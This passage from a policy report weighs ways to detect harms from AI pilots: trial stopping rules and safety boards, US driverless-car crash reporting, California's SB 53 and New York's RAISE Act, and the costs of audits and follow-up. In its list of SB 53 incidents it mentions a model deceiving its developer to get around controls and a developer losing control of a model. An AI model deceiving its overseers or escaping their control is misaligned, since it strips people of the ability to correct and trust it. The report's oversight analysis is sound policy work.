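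The board needs a stopping rule because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect and a board tests the results five times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Boards therefore usually require very strong evidence of benefit to stop a trial at an early check. They often accept weaker evidence of harm, since patients lose more if a dangerous trial continues.

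An AI pilot could use the same arrangement, but the rule has to count harms, not just complaints. In the earlier example, a rule that halted the pilot after five reports almost never halted it when a tenth of the people harmed reported the harm. If the agency had counted all the harms through follow-up and audits, the same rule would have halted the pilot 97% of the time.

Independence matters most when the operator has a reason to continue. CMS kept to its launch date after the contractor in Ohio told it the software was unfinished, and the Australian government kept recovering debts under Robodebt for years after its own lawyers warned that the method was unlawful. A board with the power to delay a launch might have prevented some of that harm.

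Most trial boards can only advise, however, and the sponsor usually appoints and pays their members. Amsterdam's Participation Council was also advisory, and the city went ahead with Smart Check over its objections. Before a pilot starts, an agency could make the board's advice harder to ignore by publishing the stopping rule and publicly promising to release the board's recommendation before any decision to expand.

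### Crash reports for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whether or not a victim complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies to named manufacturers and operators. Under the current requirements, set out in a May 2026 NHTSA notice, they must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. They no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, or update a report when they have nothing new to add.

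The lighter rules leave some gaps. According to draft comments from AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, a company must report a less severe crash only if it causes more than $1,000 in property damage and the driverless car either hit the other party or was the only vehicle involved. If another car hits a robotaxi that should have moved out of the way, and the damage is small, the company may not have to report it.

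Crash records allow a kind of safety estimate that is impossible for most AI pilots, one that doesn't rely on passengers to complain. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

A car can also endanger people without crashing. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would have missed these events. In July, the head of NHTSA had told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies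 Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A patient who waits longer for an ambulance may never learn that a robotaxi blocked it.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that federal officials are working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Police officers and firefighters could supply much of the evidence, since they see the vehicles' failures on the job and have no reason to fear the companies involved.

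### Incident reports from AI developers

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
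| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, with a definition close to California's |

SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
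- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also has to arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

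Nearly all the pilot harms in the earlier sections fall below these thresholds. The agency whose software wrongly stops payments would cause $50,000 of harm in its pilot and $5 million in a full launch, and even the larger figure is only 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold. Deleted emails, a wrongly refused injection and a false note about drug use would not count either. A chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking essential medicine could cause a death without meeting the definition, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

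The laws also apply only to companies that develop the largest models, while a welfare department or a Medicare contractor usually uses someone else's model or builds a small one. That limit is reasonable for laws about catastrophes, but it means New York's shorter deadline will make little difference to people in ordinary pilots, since neither state requires a report about what happens to them.

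A law with lower thresholds would still depend on operators finding the harm. US hospitals must report certain harms to Medicare or their state, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported few of those harms, even when their own systems had captured them. For public-sector pilots, a duty to audit a random sample and publish the result would probably reveal more than a duty to report whatever the operator notices.

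### What the methods cost

The estimates of staff time below are for the pilot of 5,000 people. They assume 10 minutes per call and 20 minutes per file, the limit the Swedish hospital set for a first reading.

| Method | Money | Delay | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active follow-up | About 830 staff hours for each round of calls | Weeks or months, until harms have had time to appear | Callers ask about money, health or family |
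| Audit of 600 cases | About 200 staff hours, plus experts for difficult cases | Until outcomes are known | Reviewers read the files of people who never complained |
| Duplicate reports | Little, if staff already log duplicates | Until later reports arrive | The operator must identify repeat callers |
| Easier and safer complaints | A new form, and payments that continue during an investigation | Almost none | People give more personal details |
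| Random first group | Little, though recruitment may be harder | Some people wait longer for a useful service | The agency must track people outside the pilot too |
| Safety board | Members' fees and a statistician | A pause if the board needs more evidence | Members see confidential results |
| Duty to report | Staff to investigate and file reports | Little, unless a regulator steps in | Reports may reveal who was harmed |

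Long checklists tire the people who use them. Allen and colleagues describe a questionnaire with 252 items, though most people finished it in under an hour. In another study, 74% of clinicians thought a detailed review of symptoms took too long, while 80% of parents found it about right for their children. An agency could ask everyone five questions about the most likely serious harms and give the full list to a random tenth of them.

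Audits seem cheap compared with the harm they might prevent. A 200-hour audit at $50 an hour costs $10,000. If the agency expanded its faulty payment software to everyone, another 990 people would lose $5,000 each, or about $5 million in total. An audit that raised the chance of stopping the expansion by one percentage point would prevent an average of about $50,000 in losses. But the agency pays for the audit, while the people it harms would bear most of the $5 million loss.

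Delay can harm people as well as take up staff time. In the earlier example of useful payment software, each extra month would leave about 200 people with preventable losses. An agency can limit the delay by starting the calls and audits in the first week of the pilot rather than at the end.

The loss of privacy is harder to put in dollars. Checking whether a system treats groups differently can require data on race, disability or nationality, which people may have good reasons to keep from the agency. Raman and colleagues want organisations that deploy AI to gather and disclose more about their users, but they warn that disclosure can do harm if it reveals sensitive information. Amsterdam reduced that risk by running the journalists' code on its own computers and giving them only the totals. An agency could let outside auditors work the same way, but the auditors would have to trust that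 its records were complete.
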